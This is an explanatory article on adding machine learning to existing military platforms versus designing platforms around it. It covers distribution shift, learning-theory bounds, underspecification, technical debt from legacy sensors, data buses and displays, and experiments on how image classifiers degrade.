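# Adding machine learning to existing military platforms or designing for it from the start: brittleness and failure under distribution shift

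## What retrofit, AI-native design and distribution shift mean

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that an engineer writes. Armed forces acquire it through retrofit or AI-native design. Retrofit adds a machine-learning component to a platform whose sensors, computers and data links were designed without it. In AI-native design, engineers plan the sensors, computers, data collection and updating around learned components from the start. Critics often say that retrofit produces brittle systems, which work in the conditions their developers had data for but fail abruptly in others.

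The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, retrofitted an F-16 fighter with an autonomy kit, meaning hardware and software that let a program control an existing vehicle. In July 2026 an AI agent (a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a task) flew the jet in Florida while a pilot monitored it from the cockpit. According to DARPA (2026), the kit reaches the flight controls and mission systems through a new interface, leaves the aircraft's core software unchanged, and lets the pilot flip a switch to change between human and AI control. DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) also mentions added instrumentation and months of ground tests before the first flight.

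The other aircraft is the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet from the American company Anduril. It is one of two prototypes for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is to supply drones that accompany crewed fighters. Anduril did not design it for remote piloting. According to the company's statement, reprinted in Mobility Engineering's *Anduril Completes First Semi-Autonomous Flight of CCA Prototype*, the aircraft follows a mission plan, manages its own controls and throttle, and lands at the push of a button. Janes (2025) reports that an operator supervised the first flight. By October 2026, an F-22 had directed a YFQ-44A in the air (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*).

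Anduril calls the jet a clean-sheet design, but The War Zone's *Anduril’s YFQ-44 Fury ‘Fighter’ Drone Has Flown (Updated)* traces it to a late-2010s concept for a drone that would play the enemy in training. Calling the jet "semi-autonomous" also doesn't mean it uses machine learning, because hand-written control code can follow a flight plan and work a throttle.

### The range between them

The lightest kind of retrofit changes nothing on the platform. For example, a program at a ground station can analyze the video a drone already sends and mark possible vehicles for an analyst. An error may mislead the analyst, but it does not affect how the aircraft flies. A deeper retrofit runs the model on the platform's existing mission computer, where it shares processing time with older software and relies on the existing sensors. An autonomy kit like the F-16's goes further by adding its own hardware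 and acting on the controls. The furthest step is AI-native design, in which engineers lay out the vehicle around learned components instead of fitting them into an older design.

A single programme can span more than one of these points. In June 2025 the German company Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab announced flights in which Helsing's agent, Centaur, controlled the movements of a Gripen E, a fighter built for a human pilot; *Are Military Avionics Systems Ready for Artificial Intelligence?* (Mobility Engineering, 2025) lists them among several such demonstrations. Three months later Helsing (2025) presented the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed jet that it described as "natively controllable" by Centaur. The Europa was then a full-size design study, and a production version was about four years away. Centaur is therefore part of a retrofit in the Gripen E and part of an AI-native design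 in the Europa. The terms mainly describe how a model relates to its host platform (the aircraft, vehicle, ship, sensor or information system in which it runs).

The host's age also does not determine how much access the developer has to it, though the two are easily confused. Access here means being able to obtain raw sensor output, calibration records and recorded data, to use enough computing power, and to install a corrected model without waiting years for permission. A manufacturer upgrading its own thirty-year-old radar may have nearly all of this, while a software company working on a new aircraft may get only the data that a published interface provides.

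Even on an aircraft designed for autonomy, the people who write the autonomy software need not be the people who chose the sensors. Air Force Times' *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026) reports that the Air Force has put outside suppliers' autonomy software into both Collaborative Combat Aircraft prototypes. Collins Aerospace supplied the software for General Atomics' YFQ-42A, and Anduril worked with Shield AI on the YFQ-44A. The Air Force integrated the software through a government-owned, open reference architecture, whose published interfaces let software from different suppliers run on the same platform. It values this arrangement because it separates mission software from any one airframe or vendor.

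Mackenzie Eaglen and John Ferrari of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argue in Breaking Defense's *Use Legacy Systems as Tech Playgrounds for Innovation* that a platform should be judged by whether it can absorb new technology rather than by its age. They point out that the reactors of a Ford-class aircraft carrier generate more than three times as much electrical power as those of the older Nimitz class, so the Ford can take on weapons that need more power than the Nimitz can supply. A comparison of old and new platforms that ignores differences in access, power and computing will wrongly attribute the effects of those differences to age.

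### How a model learns, and what shift does to it

Take a program that sorts images of vehicles into classes. Its developer collects examples, each of them an input x (the image) and a correct answer y (the label, such as "tank" or "truck"). The model, f, converts an image into a probability for each class. A loss function L scores how bad each answer is, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to reduce the average loss over all n examples:

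R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the correct class. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 for one image and 0.5 for another, so the average loss is about 1.50. The average would be close to zero if both probabilities were near 1. The developer then measures accuracy, the share of correct answers, on a test set not used in training.

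Users care about a model's average loss over all the inputs it will receive, which nobody can compute. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains why training works anyway. If the training examples and the later inputs come from the same probability distribution, the average loss over the examples approaches the true average as the number of examples grows. Without that condition the argument fails, and a good test score does not fix this, because developers commonly split training and test sets from one collection.

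Training also reinforces any regularity in the data that lowers the loss, including accidental ones. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a model trained on images of dogs sitting on grass and then given an image of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. A military model could similarly come to rely on desert sand to recognize tanks if most of the tanks in its training images stood on sand. Engineers cannot easily find such a dependence by inspection. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) explains that training sets the values of what may be billions of parameters, which a human auditor cannot read like code. It also warns that a small change in input can produce a large change in output.

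Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data, p, and that of the data it receives in use, q. The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y), and each standard kind of shift changes one factor while the other factor in the same product stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct answer does not, so q(x) ≠ p(x) while q(y | x) = p(y | x). Synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes gathered along an aircraft's path, provides a military example. The correct label for a tank stays the same when the aircraft views it from a steeper angle, but *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) notes that even fairly small changes of angle can alter which parts of a target dominate the radar return. Weather can similarly change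 how a target looks to a camera. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) built six sets of aerial images under different simulated weather conditions, with an object detector for each, so that researchers could test detectors on mixtures unlike their training data.

Pure covariate shift is an idealisation. The radar review adds that classes may become harder to separate as the angle changes. If two vehicles that gave distinct returns now give the same one, q(y | x), the probability of each class given the return, has changed as well.

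Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs, while each class looks the same, so q(y) ≠ p(y) but q(x | y) = p(x | y). *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) both give this definition, the latter under the name "prior probability shift". Suppose a ship classifier correctly flags 90 per cent of warships and wrongly flags 5 per cent of merchant ships. In a test set with equal numbers of each, about 95 per cent of its alarms are right. In a strait where one ship in a hundred is a warship, only about 15 per cent are right, although the ships look no different. Its overall accuracy still rises from 92.5 to about 95 per cent, because most of the ships are now merchant ships, which it classifies more accurately. Whether a model "fails" under shift can therefore depend on the measure.

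Concept shift changes the correct label for a given input, so q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). In the strict version, the distribution of inputs stays the same, q(x) = p(x). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* associates concept shift with classes that people define relative to some frame of reference. "Friend" and "hostile" are such classes. If an enemy captures armoured vehicles and uses them, an image once correctly labelled "friend" may now need the label "hostile", and training on more photographs with the old labels would not help.

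Researchers use the terms for distribution shift inconsistently. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the arrival of a new class as an example of label shift, whereas Tamang and colleagues put new classes under semantic shift, their broader term for a changed relation between input and answer. A vehicle type missing from the training set is most simply described as an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one unlike the training data. A classifier with no label for that vehicle type will assign it a wrong one unless its designers gave it a way to abstain.

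### Brittleness and the operational design domain

David Woods studies how complex systems cope with surprise. His *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018) defines brittleness as a rapid fall-off or collapse of performance when events push a system beyond its boundaries. The term applies to more than machine learning. Woods writes in the abstract of his lecture *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy* that he has pointed to brittleness as an obstacle to autonomous systems since 1987, and that others have repeatedly expected the next technical advance to remove it.

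*Brittle System Analysis* borrows terms from materials science to define brittleness as hardness divided by ductility, where hardness is a system's performance within its tolerance and ductility is its performance outside it. For example, a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time within its tolerance and 50 per cent outside has a brittleness of 1.9, while one that scores 80 and 70 per cent has a brittleness of about 1.1. If all errors are equally serious, the more brittle detector is still right more often overall when more than about 57 per cent of its work falls within tolerance. Brittleness matters most where unfamiliar conditions are common, or where errors made in them are more serious. The ratio does not measure how suddenly performance drops, which is part of Woods's definition.

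The operational design domain is meant to define those bounds. It is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as limits on rain or wind speed. Hodge and colleagues write that safety guarantees no longer hold outside it. The domain and the training data need not match. For a car sold in Europe, Chinese traffic signs are outside the domain and rare European signs are inside it, but the model may never learn a rare European sign if few training images show it. A system can therefore receive an OOD input while operating within its domain.

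### Four claims inside one criticism

The assertion that retrofitted machine learning is more brittle than the purpose-built kind combines four claims, which call for different evidence:

1. Learned models lose accuracy under distribution shift.
2. An older host exposes them to more shift.
3. An older host makes shift harder to notice and repair.
4. Purpose-built systems do better in practice.

Claim 1 is about machine-learning models on any platform. If true, it applies to the software of both the YFQ-44A and the F-16, to the extent that each relies on learning, so it is not by itself an argument against retrofit. Newer or more specialised models are not necessarily robust either. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) cites recent benchmarks in which foundation models (large models pre-trained on broad data) show uneven robustness,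 even when built for a particular field.

Claim 2 needs a mechanism by which the host platform affects the data. Hodge and colleagues' list of causes of covariate shift includes several candidates: a camera that blurs, a sensor mounting that degrades and vibrates, and a software module that reports temperature in a different unit from the one the rest of the system uses. New platforms can have such faults too, so the claim depends on whether older ones have more of them, or have them in forms absent from the training data.

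The same review supports claim 3 by treating OOD detection as a decision about a system's architecture, not just a feature to add. A detector's warning has to reach something that can respond, whether a human operator, a safe fallback mode or a process for updating the model. A host platform without the necessary connections may be unable to deliver the warning, so access to those connections probably matters more than the platform's age.

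Claim 4 is the one buyers care about, and it could be false even if the other three were true. A long-serving fleet may have years of recordings from conditions a new aircraft has not yet flown in, and a new design also introduces untested parts.

Advocates of incremental upgrades mostly cite the time replacement would take and the number of older systems that will remain in service. In Breaking Defense, Eaglen and Ferrari argue that the Pentagon lacks the time, money and track record to replace its older systems quickly, and they expect over three-quarters of today's forces to still be in service in 2030. James Valpiani, who managed DARPA's F-16 work until July 2026, presents converting standard jets as an efficient way to develop combat AI.

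The case for new designs comes largely from companies that sell them. Anduril argues that including autonomy in the earliest ground and flight tests tackles the hardest problem first and speeds up learning. Army Recognition contrasts this with adding autonomy after the airframe has been proven. Helsing's Stephanie Lingemann describes the Europa as having autonomy "at its core". The two approaches overlap in practice, since DARPA expects lessons from the converted F-16s to inform the Collaborative Combat Aircraft.

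## Theory and design analysis: how an older platform adds distribution shift

Learning theory can limit how much worse a model performs in use than in testing, whatever the age of its host. A standard result is the bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved for models that choose between two answers, such as "vehicle" and "no vehicle". With p and q again standing for the distributions of the training data and of the data in use, here the data from the host, every model f in a given class (say, every setting of the parameters in one neural network design) satisfies

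ε_q(f) ≤ ε_p(f) + ½ d(p, q) + λ

Here ε_p(f) is the model's error rate on data like its training data, which an ordinary test estimates, and ε_q(f) is its error rate in use, which the buyer wants to know.

The divergence d(p, q) measures how much the two sets of inputs differ for models of this class. Any two models from the class disagree on some fraction of the training inputs and some fraction of the inputs from the host. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair of models, so this half lies between 0 and 1. Ben-David and colleagues prefer this measure to more general ones because developers can estimate it from limited data and it leaves out differences that could not affect any model in the class.

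The last term, λ, is the lowest total error (error rate on p plus error rate on q) that any single model in the class can achieve. The model that achieves it is f*. If λ is large, no model in the class does well on both distributions, so a developer cannot expect to get a good model for the host by reducing errors on the training data.

The proof uses f* as a stand-in for the correct answers. On the host's data, the error rate of f is at most its rate of disagreement with f* plus the error rate of f*. Moving from the host's data to the training data changes the rate of disagreement by at most half the divergence. On the training data, the rate of disagreement is at most the sum of the two models' error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

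### Why the bound predicts no failure rate

A developer can estimate the divergence without labels by gathering inputs from the training set and from the host, then training a second model to tell them apart. If this model misclassifies a share a of the training inputs and a share b of the host's, half the divergence is about 1 − (a + b), which is 0 when the model does no better than a coin toss and 1 when it separates the two sets perfectly. With limited samples, the bound needs another term, which shrinks with more samples and grows with the flexibility of the class. Ben-David and colleagues add that finding the best separating model is computationally intractable for most useful classes, so developers have to approximate it. A poor approximation understates the divergence, so the calculated limit is no longer guaranteed.

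Suppose an invented detector has a 5 per cent error rate in testing, the second model gets 10 per cent of each set wrong, and λ is 0.03. The bound is 0.05 + 0.80 + 0.03 = 0.88, so the detector errs on at most 88 per cent of its inputs in use. Its true error rate could be 4 per cent or 80 per cent. A smudge on the host's lens might let the second model separate the two sets perfectly, which would push the bound above 100 per cent, although the smudge may have no effect on the detector's answers. In *Monitor and Recover*, Lin and Lee (2025) likewise observe that shift does not always lead to failure in machines with learned components, so they favour monitoring a system's safety directly over detecting shift in its data.

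A low divergence can also be misleading, because concept shift, as with the captured armoured vehicles, can leave it at zero. The change appears instead in λ, which a developer cannot estimate without correct labels from the host's own missions.

In a retrofit, a large divergence and a large λ need different repairs. A camera with an unfamiliar colour balance raises the divergence but may leave λ small, so one model could work with both cameras if it were trained on images from both. A sensor too coarse to distinguish two vehicle types raises λ, because the same blurred image can come from either type. Training on more images from that sensor would not fix this.

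### Models that pass the same test

The right-hand side of the bound depends on f only through its error on the training distribution, so two models with the same error there get the same bound, even if only one of them fails on the host. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) explains how two such models can arise. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training domain. For example, a model might recognise a truck by its outline or by its shadow. If both clues work throughout the test set, models that rely on either one get the same score, and their performance differs only when cloud removes the shadow.

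The 50 image classifiers tested in that paper had the same design and training data. They differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. Their accuracy varied by about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images but by about 2.4 points on pixelated ones. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) reports a similar pattern for models that look for eye disease in photographs of the retina. The seed affected results on photographs from a type of camera absent from training more than the standard tests would have suggested.

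An armed force that accepts a model based on its score on held-out images from the supplier's collection has therefore learned little about how the model will behave with the host's camera. The same applies to every later version, because a retrained model can match its predecessor's score and still make different mistakes on the aircraft. D'Amour and Heller recommend stress tests designed around the intended use, which here means using recordings from the host or a close imitation of it. Hodge and colleagues separate gaps caused by missing data from gaps that arise in training, when a model fails to learn something its data contained.

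Underspecification also affects purpose-built systems. Their designers may find it easier to get host data for testing, but they still have to run the tests.

### When targets become rare

Some shifts come from the mission and have nothing to do with the host, like the label shift that the ship classifier met in the strait. Take an invented detector with the same rates, which flags 90 per cent of targets and 5 per cent of everything else. Among 1,000 objects of which 200 are targets, it raises 180 correct alerts and 40 false ones, so 82 per cent of its alerts are right. If only 10 are targets, the share drops to 15 per cent, as it did for the ships. In general, when targets make up a share π of the objects, the share of correct alerts is

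0.90π / (0.90π + 0.05(1 − π))

Total error again falls slightly, so a bound on it would not show that the crew now has to dismiss more than five false alerts for each correct one.

Restoring the share of correct alerts to 82 per cent at the same detection rate would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. Raising the threshold, the score at which the detector issues an alert, reduces false alarms but also misses more targets. Someone has to decide how many misses are acceptable and be able to change the threshold on the host platform. Drawing on Google's experience, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) warn in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that engineers often set such thresholds by hand and that an old threshold may not suit a retrained model. A purpose-built drone with a fixed threshold would have the same problem as a converted fighter.

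### What the sensor fixes

An older platform can add its own distribution shifts at each point between the scene and the model's output. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides a learned component's life into data management, model learning, verification and deployment. It notes that choosing sensors requires an understanding of the system's requirements, its operating conditions and its host platform. In a retrofit, engineers chose the sensor years earlier, usually for a human viewer or a hand-written tracking program, and fixed its resolution, field of view, wavelength band and position on the vehicle.

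The same vehicle covers fewer pixels in images from an older sensor with coarser resolution. A vehicle 6 m long, seen side-on from 3 km, spans 6/3,000 radians, or 2 milliradians. A sensor with 0.1 milliradians per pixel shows it 20 pixels long, while an older one with 0.3 milliradians per pixel shows it less than 7 pixels long. The number of pixels covering the vehicle falls by a factor of about nine. If a model were trained on the finer images, the older sensor would have to be 1 km from the vehicle to show it at the same length as in training.

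A developer can shrink the training images threefold to match the size, but that does not reproduce the older sensor's noise, blur or contrast. Some detail also disappears altogether. A feature 0.6 m wide that covers two pixels on the finer sensor covers less than one on the coarser. If that feature is all that distinguishes two vehicle types, they may produce practically the same image beyond a certain distance, and λ then rises along with the divergence.

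A model can also learn to rely on differences between sensors. Suppose nearly all the enemy vehicles in a training set came from an old infrared camera and nearly all the friendly ones from a newer camera. A model could lower its loss by associating the grain of the old camera's images with enemy vehicles, then label too many vehicles hostile when used with that camera. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, call this a spurious correlation, a non-causal association in the training data that changes once the model is deployed. Developers who pool images from many fleets to get enough data run this risk unless each sensor contributes a similar mix of vehicles.

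A team that designs the sensor and the model together can choose a resolution suited to the smallest feature the model needs, collect training data from the position where the sensor will be mounted, and let software adjust the sensor. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) describes Lens, a method that compares images taken with different camera settings and selects the best according to the vision model's confidence. Confidence is an imperfect guide because a model can be confident and wrong. Lens works with different cameras as long as their available settings are known, so it could be used with an old camera that accepts commands but not with a new one whose settings are fixed.

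### Processing written for another user

The platform's existing software may change an image before the model receives it. Software written for a human viewer may sharpen edges, stretch contrast, compress the picture or print crosshairs and range figures across it. A model trained on clean images then receives images with a crosshair over every vehicle the crew has selected. Automatic contrast adjustment can also make a local change affect the whole frame. For instance, a fire may take up most of the brightness range and leave a nearby vehicle faint.

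Older radar processing can remove more information. If the processor passes on only a list of contacts above a set strength, the model never receives the weaker returns, even if it could have learned from their pattern. The developer can avoid most of the shift by training on the processor's output, if the manufacturer supplies enough of it, but this doesn't recover the information the processor discarded.

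A purpose-built system can send the raw signal to the model and a processed picture to the crew. A retrofit can do the same if engineers can tap the signal before it reaches the old processor. That depends on connectors, documentation and the manufacturer's consent as much as on the platform's age.

### The data bus and the computer

The capacity of the data bus, which carries messages between a platform's sensors, computers and displays, limits what the model receives. For example, a camera that takes 30 frames a second, each 640 by 480 pixels at 8 bits per pixel, produces about 74 megabits of uncompressed data a second. If an older bus can spare only 10 megabits a second, the engineers must compress the stream more than sevenfold or cut it to about four frames a second. Heavy compression adds patterns that the training images may lack. At the lower frame rate, a moving vehicle travels more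 than seven times as far between frames as it did in training, which matters if the model tracks motion.

Delay between sensors causes another mismatch. If a radar contact reaches the model a tenth of a second after the matching camera image and the object moves at 200 metres a second, the two positions differ by 20 metres. If developers aligned the clocks in the training data, the examples would not contain this error, and the model could not learn to correct for it.

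A bus message may also leave out information the model needs to interpret it. Sculley and colleagues consider it a warning sign when a machine-learning system uses plain numbers that carry no information about what they are or how to use them. An older message format might give a temperature without its unit or a position without the time of measurement. Engineers connecting the model then have to work out the missing details from documents or from people who remember them. If they guess wrong, they introduce covariate shift, even though the values look like ordinary data.

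In a new design, engineers can provide a faster link for raw sensor data and label each message with a time, a unit of measurement and a sensor version. In a retrofit, a new cable can provide some of this, but it adds weight and installation work.

The older platform's computer can cause a different kind of mismatch. If it is too slow for the model the developer tested, engineers may store the parameters with fewer digits, remove parts of the network, shrink the images or run the model less often. The first two changes alter the model itself, so its original test score no longer describes the version on board, even if the data have not changed. Shrinking the images changes the inputs. Repeating the ordinary test may miss the damage, since models with nearly equal scores can perform differently under stress. A platform designed for machine learning can include enough computing power from the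 start, but later models may need more than it provides.

### What the crew can see

An older display may be able to show only a box around each object. The model may give one object a probability of 0.51 and another 0.99, but with a threshold of 0.5 the crew sees two identical boxes. The display also can't show that an input is unlike the training data unless someone changes its software. Although these limits don't cause shift, they make it harder for the crew to notice, particularly in the rare-target case, where each false alert looks the same as a correct one.

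The display can also affect future training data. If analysts examine only the objects that the model marks, they will label its false alarms but rarely find the targets it missed. Sculley and colleagues call it a direct feedback loop when a model influences the selection of its own training data, and they suggest some randomization to reduce the effect. For a military sensor, this could mean sending analysts a random sample of unmarked images, which the host would have to be able to store and deliver.

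Other systems may use the model's outputs without its developers knowing. If the host writes detections into a shared list of tracks, a route planner or a second aircraft may read them. Sculley and colleagues call such users "undeclared consumers". A change that helps the crew, such as lowering the detection threshold to catch more targets, could fill the planner's list with false obstacles. New systems can control who reads each output. Older networks may let any connected unit read it, although an open architecture on a new aircraft could also make undeclared use easy if nobody tracks it.

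### What the host records

Developers need recordings from the host platform to check whether its data differ from the training data. Ben-David and colleagues' estimate of divergence needs only unlabelled inputs, but they must be in the form the model received. An older recorder designed for reviewing missions may save the cockpit picture and discard the sensor signal. Comparing that picture with the training images would not measure how much the model's actual inputs differ from those images.

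Labelled recordings are more useful still. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training on a mixture, in which the developer gives weight α to errors on data from the host and 1 − α to errors on the original data. The gap between this weighted error and the true error in use is at most

(1 − α)(½ d(p, q) + λ)

Setting α to 0.5 halves the possible gap due to shift compared with using no host data, and setting it to 1 removes that gap. However, if the developer has only a few labelled host examples, a high α makes the result depend on chance variation in a small sample. The best weight depends on both the divergence and the amount of data from each source.

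Developers can also use recordings to reweight training examples. Liu and colleagues describe methods that give more weight to kinds of examples that are more common in use than in training. Under covariate shift, the ideal weight is q(x)/p(x), and the developer needs samples from the host to estimate it. Reweighting cannot add weight to an input that is absent from the training set, however common that input is in use.

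Even a platform with good recorders provides data only from the missions it has flown. Hodge and colleagues list sampling bias as a cause of covariate shift, because some data are too expensive or dangerous to collect. Years of peacetime patrols would not show how a sensor performs in wartime smoke and jamming. This gap affects both old and new platforms.

A retrofit can add its own recorders. The Air Force fitted extra instrumentation to its converted F-16s, which suggests that an autonomy kit can provide data the original aircraft did not save. A program running at a ground station has less data to use if it receives only the video the drone was already sending.

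### How later changes reach the model

Updating another part of the host platform can change a model's inputs even on a familiar mission. Sculley and colleagues summarise the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model combines its inputs, so a change in one can alter how much the others matter. They point out that even a correction can do harm. If a thermal camera has always read two degrees too high and the model has learned from those readings, fixing the calibration improves the data for every other user but gives the model values that no longer match its training.

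As a safeguard, developers can keep giving the model a frozen version of the signal until they have tested the model with the new one. Sculley and colleagues caution that frozen versions can become outdated and that maintaining several copies costs money. If aircraft in a fleet carry three versions of a sensor and two versions of its processing software, the model may receive six different kinds of input under the same name, and a test on one aircraft would cover only one of them.

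Older platforms may also be slow to accept a corrected model. If the learned component is part of a large software release, the correction has to wait for the rest of that release and for any recertification, and the enemy may repaint its vehicles or change its radar signals in the meantime. Ashmore and colleagues describe updating as part of deployment, either through offline maintenance or through learning during operation, with data from use feeding back into the earlier stages of development. A platform that records little data and rarely accepts new software hinders both the retraining of the model and the installation of the updated version.

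Engineers designing a new host can separate the model from the flight-critical software, label its data with version numbers and allow rollback to an earlier version of the model. None of this requires a new airframe. DARPA's F-16 kit leaves the core software alone and works through an added interface, so a retrofit can have some of the same separation. The model then depends on that interface behaving as it did in training.

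### Hidden technical debt

In software engineering, technical debt is work that a quick solution postpones and makes more expensive later. Sculley and colleagues argue that machine learning is particularly prone to it, because a system's behaviour depends on data and ordinary tools for checking code do not track that dependence. The debt can remain hidden until someone changes part of the system.

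Much of the debt lies in "glue code", which moves data into and out of a general-purpose learning package. Sculley and colleagues estimate that a mature system might be at most 5 per cent machine-learning code and at least 95 per cent glue code. Glue code tends to tie the system to the peculiarities of one package, which makes it expensive to try another. They suggest that writing "a clean native solution" may cost less than reusing a generic package. Data preparation can also become what they call a pipeline jungle, as engineers add conversions and intermediate files one at a time. They say redesigning it from the ground up takes a major investment but can dramatically reduce later costs.

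This partly supports AI-native design. An integrator who cannot change an old radar, bus or display has to put every adjustment into the software between them and the model, and each adjustment is another place where the data in use can differ from the training data. But a "native solution" in the paper means purpose-written learning software instead of a reused package. An armed force could write such software for an old aircraft, or fill a new one with generic packages and glue code. Sculley and colleagues also recommend wrapping packages in common interfaces, which is close to what an open architecture does. Either kind of platform can have an open architecture.

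A retrofit may produce what Sculley and colleagues call a correction cascade. Suppose an aircraft already has a program that classifies radar contacts, and a contractor trains a model to correct its mistakes. The model now depends on the original program's errors. If the manufacturer later improves that program, the combined result may get worse until the contractor retrains the model. This can lead to a deadlock in which nobody can improve one part without making the whole system worse. Sculley and colleagues prefer to teach the original model the corrections directly, or to accept the cost of building a separate model. The first option is unavailable if the older program does not learn or if its owner does not share the code.

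Inputs that contribute little are another source of debt. A model may use both an old identification code and its replacement because the host supplies both during a transition. When engineers switch off the old code, the model can fail on objects for which it still relied on that code. Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly testing with each input left out to find unnecessary inputs. Platforms that have been upgraded several times probably have more of these overlapping signals, although the paper doesn't compare old systems with new ones.

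The paper's evidence is experience from one company, whose engineers could alter much of the software around their models. It gives no failure rates and states that technical debt has no strict measure. For military platforms, it supports a list of things to check, but it cannot show that a retrofitted aircraft will fail more often than a new one.

### Whether age is the cause

Moving a model from one new vehicle to another can create the same sensor mismatch as a retrofit. In the simulations in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (Embacher, Holtz and colleagues, 2025), detectors lost an average of 19.6 points of accuracy when the cameras moved between the positions typical of a large car and a small one. The loss was about the same in both directions, so the researchers attributed it to overfitting to one camera arrangement rather than a fault in either arrangement.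 An old sensor position is similarly harmless unless the model was trained on a different one, in which case it may reduce accuracy.

Not every change of sensor lowers performance much. In *UniISP* (2026), image-processing software trained on Sony camera data came within 2.1 points of the paper's raw-data baseline when used on Nikon images. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) compared models trained for different sensor arrangements and found that their parameters differed least, in relative terms, in the part that produces the final answers. It concluded that the sensors mainly affect the early and middle stages. If so, a developer might keep much of what a model has learned about vehicle types and adapt the stages that handle the sensor's signal, but would still need data from the new sensor and permission to install the result.

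An old sensor may even have an advantage. Suppose a patrol aircraft has used the same radar for 15 years and its operator has kept raw recordings from several seas and seasons. A model trained on those recordings would receive nearly the same signals in use, so the divergence could be small. A new drone with a better radar may have only simulated data and a few months of test flights. Its engineers may also change the antenna, the processing and the flight software during that time, and each change can make earlier recordings less representative. The ability to update a new system quickly allows faster repairs, but it also gives developers more occasions to alter the model's inputs.

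Dividing the work among companies, as on the two Collaborative Combat Aircraft prototypes, can also remove some of the expected benefits of AI-native design. If the interface does not pass on the raw signal, a supplier of autonomy software gains nothing from the newer antenna.

The argument against older hosts is strongest when a model comes from another platform, the host discards information the model needs, and nobody can record the model's inputs or replace the model quickly. The argument is weak when the developer trained the model on that host's own recordings and can still access the signal. To isolate the effect of age, researchers would have to give the developers for the older and newer hosts similar amounts of data from their own hosts, similar computing power and the same freedom to update, then test both models in conditions that neither training set covers. If the older host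 still did worse, the most likely remaining cause would be its sensor, which might, for example, capture too few pixels on a distant vehicle.

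## Controlled experiments: changed sensors, conditions and hardware

In a laboratory, researchers can keep a trained model unchanged and alter only the picture, the camera or the computer, so any loss of accuracy comes from that change. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, tested image classifiers this way and disputed the common description of them as brittle. He argued that they make too many errors for critical systems even in familiar conditions, and that in unfamiliar ones they get worse gradually instead of failing suddenly.

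### How gradually image classifiers get worse

Lohn took 1,000 random images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and degraded them in ten ways, each at ten strengths. He applied three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, darkening, brightening, one large patch that hid part of the image, and many small patches that hid about the same area. He ran the 100 altered sets through five networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs (VGG-16, VGG-19, InceptionV3, Xception and ResNet-50) without retraining them.

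Accuracy mostly fell gradually. Under one kind of blur, it dropped roughly in a straight line and then levelled off well above chance. Many small patches, which resemble falling snow, reduced accuracy more than one large patch. The two VGG networks handled changes in brightness fairly well, while Inception handled noise well but brightening and darkening badly. A buyer who ran only one of these stress tests could therefore choose the wrong network.

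The size of the steps partly determines how gradual a decline looks. Lohn lengthened the sides of the large patch by equal amounts, so the hidden area grew with the square of the step, and he notes that this affects the shape of the curve. He also set lower maximum strengths for two kinds of noise because they impaired the networks' performance more than people's. Some curves still fell suddenly.

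A system whose performance declines gradually as conditions worsen in the laboratory can also fail abruptly in use. An aircraft that flies into cloud may go from the mildest degradation to the strongest in a few seconds. Woods's definition of brittleness covers this case even if the decline measured in the laboratory is smooth.

Lohn compared machines with humans by using published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech-to-text program, rather than by testing people on his altered images. On clear recordings of people reading aloud, the program got 5.2 per cent of words wrong and human listeners 5.8 per cent. On recordings with real background noise, the program got 21.6 per cent wrong and the listeners 11.8 per cent. Lohn concluded that the program was less robust than people but still worked to some extent.

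### The reliability that safety standards ask for

Lohn's other argument concerns performance in familiar conditions. He compares classifiers with the approximate failure rates that safety standards tolerate, which in aviation run from one failure in a thousand hours for low-risk systems to one in a billion hours for the most critical. A classifier that processes ten images a second handles 10 × 3,600 × 1,000 = 36 million images in a thousand hours. If a single wrong label counts as a failure, even the low-risk level requires an accuracy of

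1 − 1/36,000,000 ≈ 0.99999997

The least demanding level in the car industry's standard is a thousand times stricter.

The best ImageNet classifiers of 2020 had accuracy percentages in the high 80s. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) puts the best at close to 91 per cent. At ten images a second, going from 88 to 91 per cent cuts errors from 4,320 to 3,240 an hour, which makes almost no difference to Lohn's argument.

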